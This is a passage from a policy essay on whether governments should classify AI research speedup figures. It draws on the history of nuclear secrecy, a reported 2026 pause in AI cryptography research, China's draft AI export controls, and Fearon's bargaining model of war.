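Before the government sued, readers could have dismissed Morland's explanation as an amateur's guess. By asking a court to suppress it, officials showed foreign weapons programs that he was close to the truth. A lawsuit over a leaked speedup estimate would confirm the leak in the same way.

### What atomic secrecy bought and cost

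*Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States* (2021), by the historian of science Alex Wellerstein, traces the system from its wartime origins. In his account, people inside the system argued about it from the beginning. David Lilienthal, the Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, wanted much less secrecy than Congress would accept.

It is hard to say how much secrecy delayed other countries, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. After the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, every government could learn that such a weapon was possible, but the design stayed secret. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb eight years later, while China took less than three years to get from one to the other. Keeping the design secret may have delayed France considerably, but it apparently did little to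 hold back China.

The harm from secrecy is easier to document. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the results. Britain spent years repeating the work, tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close cooperation with the United States only in 1958.

Secrecy also endangered the people doing the work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing uranium solution in amounts that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know about the danger because the army had not told them what the material was for. Feynman had to explain some of the physics to them before they could handle the uranium safely. An AI company that hid the abilities of its research agents from its own security staff would run a similar risk.

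Several official reviews concluded that the government classified far too much. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force, whose members included the hydrogen bomb physicist Edward Teller, suggested that the government could classify perhaps 90% less scientific and technical information. It thought that such information was unlikely to stay secret for five years and might become known to others within one. In 1995 a National Research Council panel urged the Department of Energy to guard a few real secrets well and release the rest.

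In 1997, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know. Officials overuse it partly because releasing a damaging document may end their career, while classifying a harmless one is rarely punished. An official deciding whether to release a speedup estimate would face the same incentives, and after a year the estimate would probably be out of date.

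### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026 the American government obtained secrecy about AI research without using any of these laws, as far as the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

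Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Anthropic had been holding back AI-powered cryptography work since October, that Google nearly stopped its own in November, and that OpenAI also paused. The first public sign came on November 30, when the news site The Information reported OpenAI's pause. The NSA issued a general warning about encryption on December 2, and newspapers reported its requests to the companies over the following days.

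In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government promptly and agreed to "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery.

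The statement did not mention that the companies had just paused at the government's request. It made a fairly pointed argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would go further. AI industry researchers might need security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, and the NSA might see important code-breaking results first. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often demands clearances from people who work for it but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), the NSA's directive would also bar academic researchers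 from using AI tools for such work, and the directive's legal authority is unclear.

On December 8 the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies targeting their technology and staff (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). In that statement, the NSA did not say whether it had requested the pauses or planned to require clearances.

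OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. His reasoning doesn't automatically extend to speedups in AI research. Delaying publication of a flaw in a widely used cipher gives people time to replace the cipher before attackers learn how to read their secrets, but a speedup isn't a flaw that anyone can patch.

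Critics doubted that the restrictions would work even for cryptography. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He was also concerned that the NSA both protects codes and breaks them, so outsiders can't tell which purpose a request for secrecy serves (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack if researchers can't look for weaknesses.

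The episode suggests that the limits of classification law may matter less than they appear to. Three rival companies stopped valuable work, and the secret held for months. A developer has many reasons to agree to requests from an agency that can help protect it from spies and may influence whether it can release its next model. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what he likens to a "secret regulatory regime". If officials asked developers to stop publishing speedup estimates, the developers might agree, and then no court would review the request.

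### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's government published draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In July, officials had discussed with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

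The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or central government functions, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Other technologies would need a license. A large model's core technology would fall under this requirement if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable, according to 荣智慧 (2026) in the Chinese magazine 南风窗.

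The proposed controls have broad exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry took comments until November 15. Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers while awaiting the final rules.

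Under this draft, a Chinese developer could apparently still publish its speedup figure, because a figure transfers no technology, but it might need a license to share its method. One of the license triggers for agent systems is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, if the system also meets standards for speed and consistency. A system that automates AI research could easily coordinate that many, since OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in a single group for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Like American export controls, the draft therefore protects methods much better than speedup figures.

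### The case for classifying speedups

A government might want to classify speedups because it can't rely on companies to guard information that affects national security. A developer decides how much to spend on protection, but a secrecy law could require cleared staff and secure buildings, and impose criminal penalties for leaks. These measures would protect the method behind a speedup more than its size, which a foreign intelligence service may learn anyway.

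A law against publishing speedups would also bind all American developers at once. When disclosure is voluntary, investors may read a company's silence as bad news, which pushes companies to reveal more than they would like. If no company may publish a speedup, investors can't infer anything about a particular company from its silence. Developers that regret having to advertise their progress might welcome the rule.

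If speedups were classified, a company that fears leaks might also tell an agency more, because everyone who read its report would hold a clearance. But American law already protects trade secrets that companies give to federal agencies, so the government can receive this information in confidence without classifying it. Classification would mainly add the power to stop the company itself from disclosing it.

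### The case against

If a speedup were a state secret, outsiders without clearance could no longer check it. METR would need cleared staff to examine the evidence and official permission to publish its conclusions. In November, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but a government reviewer could remove that disclosure too. Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full report, though it was free to share it. If the report had contained classified material, Anthropic might have needed the American government's consent.

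Classification would also keep information from investors. A long-standing SEC rule bars companies from including classified information in the documents they use to sell shares. If the government had classified such information, people buying Anthropic's stock might never have seen its statement that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

An employee who tells an evaluator about a misleading speedup estimate today may be fired or sued, and might go to prison if the estimate were classified. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly enforce that rule when they can't see what officials have hidden.

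Clearance rules would also remove many researchers from the work, because the government generally grants clearances only to American citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who earned their first degree abroad have since become citizens, but a clearance requirement would still exclude a large share of the field. One of Reuters' two sources said some foreign cryptographers were already at risk of losing access to their own work.

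Redwood Research's model of AI progress gives a rough estimate of what a developer would lose if it had to exclude 40% of its researchers but kept the same chips. If the remaining staff got 40% less done than the full staff had, research on algorithms would slow by about a quarter and overall AI progress by about 16%. The loss would be smaller if the remaining staff could take over the most important projects, and larger if the excluded researchers were unusually good or joined a competitor.

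Even a short interruption matters when the lead is small. One of Reuters' sources said the cryptography pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. That pause affected a single field, whereas clearing thousands of people who work on the core of AI research could take longer and would affect everything the companies build.

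Many of these drawbacks would be smaller if the government classified only specific methods and left headline figures public. But the reviews of atomic secrecy suggest that officials would find it hard not to extend secrecy to related information. If a total ban on speedup figures made all American developers stop publishing estimates at once, foreign intelligence services would notice, much as a Soviet physicist noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared.

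## Hidden breakthroughs in history and what followed

American scientists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, before their government told them to, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the missing papers. The table compares this case with five others in which people hid a breakthrough or the lack of one.

| Case | The secret | Kept from | For how long | What ended it | What the secrecy changed |
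|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, from 1940 | Results pointing to reactors and plutonium | Germany above all | About five years | Hiroshima, then publication | May have left German scientists on the wrong track, but alerted a Soviet one |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | The American effort to build an atomic bomb | Germany, the Soviet Union, most of Congress and the public | Three years from the public, much less from Soviet spies | Espionage, then Hiroshima | Prevented public debate and delayed the Soviet Union only somewhat |
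| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1905–1906 | Details of a faster battleship with more heavy guns | Other navies | About a year | Britain showed off the ship | Helped Britain to a head start of less than two years |
| Public-key cryptography, 1973–1997 | A way to send secret messages without first sharing a key | Everyone without clearance | 24 years | Britain published it | Delayed public use by about four years and cost the inventors the credit |
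| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–1992 | A program that violated a treaty | The other parties to the treaty | 17 years, with growing suspicion | An accident, defectors and a new president | Let the program grow with little foreign pressure |
| Bomber and missile gaps, 1955–1961 | How few long-range weapons the Soviet Union had | The United States | One or two years for bombers, about four for missiles | Spy planes and satellites | Strengthened the case for an American buildup |

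### When silence is a clue

In early 1939 physicists realised that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to hold back their results. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date and postpone printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Several American laboratories and leading British physicists agreed.

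The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and feared they would struggle to raise money if others published first. They had also seen a news release that made it seem an American laboratory had already announced their main result. On April 22 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

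Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result but kept it secret when a senior colleague asked him to. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

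By that summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening American papers on fission, without government participation. *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers after the war, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had been trying to get officials to restart fission research, which the German invasion had interrupted. When he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, he correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the bomb in Britain and America, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that he was not sure the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

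Flyorov could learn something from the silence because American physicists had published so much before it. Suppose he had put the chance of a secret project at 20%. If silence was 95% likely with such a project and 5% likely without one, it should have raised his estimate to 83%. Silence from an AI developer that rarely publishes its research is weaker evidence. If the developer had a 60% chance of publishing nothing even without a secret, and the other figures stayed the same, its silence would raise the estimate from 20% to only 28%.

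People who assume they are ahead have little reason to ask why their rivals have stopped publishing, so they can easily miss a possible sign of a hidden breakthrough. German physicists could also have noticed that fission research had disappeared from American journals, but when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first thought somebody had fooled the Americans into believing they had an atomic bomb.

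### Knowing a secret and acting on it

Soviet intelligence soon had much better evidence than missing papers. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says the British report reached Moscow in October 1941, with an estimate that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Soviet leaders did nothing at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, but the work stayed small. In May 1945 Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

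By then, spies inside the American project were supplying details of the bomb itself. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security*, dated July 10, 1945, told Beria to expect the first American test that day. It described a plutonium bomb with the power of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on July 16, and the explosion was three to four times as powerful.

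Stalin may have seen this information before he left for the Potsdam conference, where President Truman told him in passing that America had a powerful new weapon. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, later said they had kept the conversation vague so that Stalin would not hurry into the war against Japan. Witnesses disagree about whether Stalin thanked Truman, said he hoped America would use the bomb against Japan, or only nodded.

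Stalin knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, but Holloway believes the bombing still came as a shock to him. Years of secret reports had led to only a small Soviet program. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. Hiroshima doesn't explain the whole change, because the end of the war in Europe had also freed people and money. Still, a rival that hears from a spy that AI is speeding up AI research may do much less about it than one that sees the results.

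Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. The first Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949. Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date without intelligence about the American bomb, which implies a saving of two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the Soviet Union saved any time, because its scientists had to check everything they received, though he accepts that the spies reduced the scientists' uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but finds it plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

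General Groves worried that Congress would discover the Manhattan Project's enormous cost and cut off its money. According to the same study, his security measures largely kept Germany, American politicians and the public from finding out about the project, but failed to stop Soviet spies. The Soviet government therefore knew more about the project than the Americans who might have debated it in advance.

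### How long before others find the same thing

Secrecy can't protect an idea from somebody who works it out independently. Before the bomb projects began, Rudolf Peierls published most of the method for calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch, both refugee physicists in Britain, used it in a memorandum showing that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Britain classified the memorandum, but two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used Peierls's published paper to reach their own estimate of ten kilograms in 1941.

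Public-key cryptography shows that keeping a discovery secret for years may protect little. Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before exchanging messages. In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued that this was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

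Researchers outside government published very similar methods in 1976 and 1977. According to The Aperiodical, Cocks was four years ahead of the inventors of RSA, the best known of these methods. GCHQ began releasing six papers from its own work only in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Whitfield Diffie, one of the outside inventors, accepted that both groups had made the discovery. The secrecy therefore kept the method from the public for about four years, then for the next twenty hid only who had found it first.

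GCHQ also got little use out of its lead. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the agency was considering applications and that many people still worried about impostors. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman with introducing digital signatures as well as public-key cryptography, and says these ideas underlie most internet security protocols in regular use. An AI developer that hides a research method keeps rivals from copying it, but also gives up whatever uses and improvements outsiders would have found.

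HMS *Dreadnought* was kept secret for an even shorter time. Britain laid the ship's keel on October 2, 1905, and sent it on its first cruise on January 5, 1907. It carried ten 12-inch guns and could travel at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most British battleships. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, restricted information about the design during construction and publicized the ship heavily afterwards. But Wright points out that designers elsewhere were already planning ships armed only with big guns. Germany began building its first such ship in the summer of 1907, less than two years after Britain.

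Critics complained that Fisher had made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete and let Germany start again on nearly equal terms. According to 1914-1918-online, a new naval race with Germany began in 1906, but Britain never lost its lead. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. That lead came from building more ships, since everyone had known for years what the *Dreadnought* could do.

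### Racing against a weakness

In the 1950s the Soviet Union hid how few long-range weapons it had. American observers saw new heavy bombers fly over Moscow at an air show in July 1955, and intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred by 1960. It had fewer than 200. Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach report in the CIA's official history of the U-2 spy plane that photographs from July 1956 covered nine Soviet bomber bases and showed none of the new heavy bombers.

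The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fed a similar fear about missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few.

American secrecy helped these false alarms persist. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that cast doubt on them, but he could not publish the pictures without admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace. When John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, voters could not check Eisenhower's denial against the photographs. An AI developer would have the same difficulty denying a rumored speedup if it could not publish its evidence.

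The American buildup continued after officials knew the truth about Soviet strength, and it helped prompt a Soviet buildup. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Holloway estimates that the Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. Soviet leaders had gained prestige by exaggerating their strength, but after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they decided they had to match the American numbers to be treated as equals.

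The decision to build a hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, followed a similar course. Most American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, according to Houghton. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton as saying in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviet test in 1949 therefore came as a shock. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that supporters of the hydrogen bomb then won the argument in Washington by warning that the Soviet Union might be ahead on that weapon too.

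Soviet scientists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Beria did not act on the recommendation until Truman announced the American program at the end of January 1950. Beria then asked for draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them in late February. Truman's announcement thus sped up the Soviet program. The American program had itself started partly because the Soviet Union kept secret how little it had done.

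The Soviet Union appears to have raced against an American biological weapons program that no longer existed. President Nixon ended that program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own program. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, did much of the work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe a widespread belief among Soviet officials that the Americans were cheating too.

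An accident in April 1979 released anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty banning such weapons. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

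Western governments did not respond by building biological weapons, so the secret did not start a two-sided arms race. Secrecy did protect the program from diplomatic pressure, which Britain and the United States applied privately after Pasechnik defected. Alibek says he was not convinced that the Americans had stopped until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement. Rivals may also disbelieve AI developers that truthfully say they have no large speedup, or that they have slowed down, until somebody can check.

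### Hiding a pace of progress

A speedup in AI research is harder to demonstrate than an atomic bomb. One explosion proved that the bomb worked, but a developer can show that its research has become faster only by comparing its progress over time. The British naval scare of 1909 may therefore be a closer parallel to a hidden speedup than the *Dreadnought*, because the supposed secret was how fast Germany was building battleships.

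The Admiralty believed that Germany was secretly building battleships faster than its published program allowed. Winston Churchill and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, David Lloyd George, opposed a large response, but the cabinet accepted the Admiralty's evidence and Britain ordered eight new ships instead of four. Churchill later wrote that Germany had built no secret dreadnoughts. Germany had promised contracts for some ships early, but British officials had projected this small change several years ahead and arrived at an alarming number. Forecasts of AI progress can go wrong in the same way if they assume that a speedup will last. Doubling the pace of research for three years adds three extra years of progress, while doubling it for six months adds only half a year.

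Outsiders could see shipyards, and a battleship took two or three years to build. AI research is harder to see, but its results reach customers. Suppose a developer releases each model six months after it starts using it internally, and outsiders notice a speedup once the released models are half a year ahead of the old trend. If AI progress becomes s times as fast, they notice 0.5 + 0.5/(s − 1) years after the speedup begins.

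| Speedup | Time before outsiders notice | Extra progress inside the company by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 years | 0.6 years' worth |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 0.75 years' worth |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year's worth |
| 3 | 9 months | 1.5 years' worth |

A large speedup stays hidden for less time than a small one, but the developer gains more while it is hidden. The developer could keep the secret longer by releasing weaker models or none, though it would lose sales to rivals. Outsiders could also misread the trend, since progress is uneven and more computing power can also speed it up.

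Hydrogen bomb tests also left traces, and they show what a rival can learn from a result without knowing the method. In November 1952 the United States tested a device that exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT. In 1996 Holloway listed this test among the events that made Soviet work more urgent. By 2018 he had seen documents showing that Soviet leaders did not know how powerful the device was and were not even sure what kind it was, so they paid the test only limited attention.

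The Soviet Union began sending up aircraft to collect radioactive debris before the next big American test, in March 1954. The samples showed that the Americans had a hydrogen bomb, but Holloway does not think Soviet scientists learned the design from the debris. They found a similar design themselves that spring and tested it in November 1955. Shortly before the test, they wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought so "judging by the yields".

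A yield is a single number, like a headline speedup figure, and Soviet scientists inferred from it that a much better design probably existed. This is some evidence that publishing a speedup figure can help rivals. But the Soviet scientists had already spent years on a design that didn't work, so they had a particular reason to look for another.

The atomic cases probably understate how quickly a rival could use a stolen AI method. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by June 1945 and still needed four years, partly because they had too little uranium and no reactors. Kurchatov thought that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor alone. A leading AI developer already has chips, data and trained staff, so it might start using a useful method within months.

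### The secrets nobody has found

All six cases are secrets that eventually came out, and they may differ from the secrets that didn't. Suppose governments and companies have kept 100 important secrets, half of them easy for others to rediscover and half hard. If 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones are now public, a historian would know of 45 easy secrets and 5 hard ones. The historian would conclude that 90% of important secrets are easy to rediscover, when only half are.

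Some well-known cases came close to staying hidden. The Soviet Union did not announce its 1949 atomic test. The United States had only just set up a system that could detect one, and Holloway thinks the test might otherwise have remained secret. If GCHQ had never released its papers on public-key cryptography, the public would still credit the discovery to the researchers who published it. Historians also write more about secrets that mattered. They would be unlikely to write about a developer that hid a speedup for six months and then lost it because its researchers had run out of easy discoveries.

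The bias is weaker where a political collapse opened many files at once, whether or not anyone had already discovered what was in them. Much of the evidence about Stalin's reactions became available this way, so it is a better guide than the famous leaks to how leaders respond to a rival's secrets. Even that sample has gaps. In 1996, foreign scholars still could not access the Russian Presidential Archive, which holds the papers of the top Soviet policymakers.

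## Surprise and miscalculation between states

A government that misjudges how fast a rival's AI research is moving may end up in a war that both sides would rather have avoided. Political scientists usually explain such wars with an argument from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) about why states fight when a negotiated settlement would leave them better off.

### Why states fail to find a bargain

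Suppose two states must divide something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war costs each of them 10. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. Fearon concludes that explaining a war requires showing what kept the two sides from agreeing on such a split, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

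Disagreement about who is stronger can prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If each were certain of victory and valued war at 90 after its costs, no split could satisfy both. But Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other does not. That leaves the question of why they don't simply tell each other.

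Fearon accepts that real analysts can also look at the same facts and disagree, but he sets this aside as a limit on their rationality. This limit matters a good deal with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two states might each expect to win. Either might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

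### Bargaining with a rival that may have accelerated

Now suppose that A may have used a secret AI research speedup to build better weapons. B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has done this. If A has, it would win a war with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. B makes A a single offer, which A can either accept or reject by going to war.

Without the speedup, A accepts any offer of at least 40. With it, war is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A, so A fights if B offers less than 70.

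| B offers A | A has not accelerated (80%) | A has accelerated (20%) | B's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts, B keeps 60 | War, worth 10 to B | 50 |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

B does better on average by offering 40, although this carries a 20% risk of war. If B thinks the chance of a speedup is q, offering 40 brings it 60 − 50q on average, which is more than 30 as long as q is below 60%. B can therefore choose a substantial risk of war even when it is careful and knows the odds.

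B is more cautious when war would bring heavier losses. If each side suffered losses of 60 in a war, B would risk one only when the chance of a speedup was below about 14%, and at 20% it would make the safe offer. Two nuclear powers would have even more to lose, but they may disagree about whether a crisis could end in nuclear war. A state that thinks it couldn't will act as if its losses would be small.

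### Why A cannot simply announce its strength

If B believed A's announcements, A would get 70 by saying that it had accelerated, whether or not it had. B knows this, so B learns nothing from the announcement and still offers 40.

On July 18, 1914, the German official in charge of foreign affairs predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but according to Fearon, German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

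A could prove its strength instead, but in this example it would gain nothing by doing so. It gets 70 if it provides proof and accepts B's new offer, and it expects 70 if it stays quiet and fights. B bears all of the loss from war, getting 10 instead of 30. If the proof also revealed something useful to B and cut A's chance of winning to 0.7, A would get only 60 by providing it.

A would have more reason to offer proof if it could bargain for a share of the savings from peace. If the savings were split evenly, A would get 80 by proving its full strength, and offering proof would be worthwhile as long as A's chance of winning stayed above 0.7.

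Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and rejected Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, and Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost.

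States can make claims more believable by doing something that a weaker state would find too difficult or dangerous. Mobilising troops is the usual example, but it can cause the war it was meant to prevent. A state whose AI greatly speeds up AI research could take the safer option of publishing results its rival can't match, such as a long series of mathematical proofs, while keeping the method secret. The rival would learn that the state's AI was excellent, but not much about who would win a war.

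Fearon also assumes that leaders know their own state's strength. That may be false if AI companies hide their speedups from their own government. In the example, if A had accelerated but didn't know its strength, it would accept 40 and there would be no war, at least until it found out and demanded more.

### When a promise cannot hold

States can also fight when both know exactly how strong they are. Suppose A and B divide something worth 100 every year for five years, and a war in the first year would settle the division for all five years. They are equally strong now, but both know that A's faster research will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.8 after the first year.

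For each state, fighting at once is worth 0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240. Dividing everything evenly for five years would give each 250, so both prefer that to war. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep a promise to divide evenly. It can push B down to what B would get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 400 − 10 = 70 for the last four years. Even if A gave B the whole 100 in the first year, B would end up with only 170, less than the 240 from fighting at once, so B attacks while it still has an even chance.

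Fearon stresses that a state may start a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. For example, he thinks the United States fought the 1991 war over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining control over the oil market, not because it expected Iraq to invade the United States. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

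A bargain is even harder to reach when whoever attacks first has an advantage. In the earlier example, two equal states divide a single 100. If a surprise attack, perhaps by hacking the other side's command systems, raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.6, attacking is worth 50 to each state, and only an exactly even split leaves neither tempted to attack. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defense. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to hold up even against superintelligence. But the fear alone could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

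The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats unreliable promises as the greater danger. A very large speedup in AI research fits that explanation well because it could shift power further and faster than ordinary economic growth does. The shift would be smaller if a state needed years to turn better AI into better weapons, since its rival would also have time to build them.

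Fearon's model suggests a way out for A, which is to give away or limit the source of its growing strength. A might slow its research or let B use its best models, but B would have to be able to check that A was doing so.

### What openness changes

Hiding a speedup in state A's AI research is dangerous because state B may underestimate A and offer too little in negotiations. There is also a danger if B knows about a speedup, or imagines one, since it may try to stop it before A gets stronger. Openness can correct an underestimate or dispel an imagined speedup, but revealing a real one may give B a reason to act early.

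Suppose B can sabotage A's data centers before a speedup takes effect. A speedup would let A claim 70 a year instead of 40, so B would lose 120 over four years. Sabotage would prevent this, but B would lose 60, including from A's retaliation. B therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a speedup is above 50%. The table compares this decision with B's earlier decision about what to offer A when A may already have accelerated, assuming B's estimates are right on average.

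| B's estimate that A has a speedup | Risk of war from a low offer, if secret | The same, if public | Risk of sabotage, if secret | The same, if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

Openness always removes the risk that B offers too little. When B is complacent, as in the first row, openness also makes sabotage more likely, because B learns of speedups it would otherwise have ignored. When B is already suspicious, openness makes sabotage less likely, because if A has no speedup, it can show this. Under secrecy, 30% of the attacks in the second row would hit a country with no speedup.

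The missile gap was an imagined Soviet lead of this kind, and the United States responded by expanding its own arsenal instead of attacking. B can usually respond in a similar way, by expanding its own AI research, which gives it less reason to sabotage A's. Preventive action is therefore most likely when B thinks it can no longer catch up.

### What states choose to reveal

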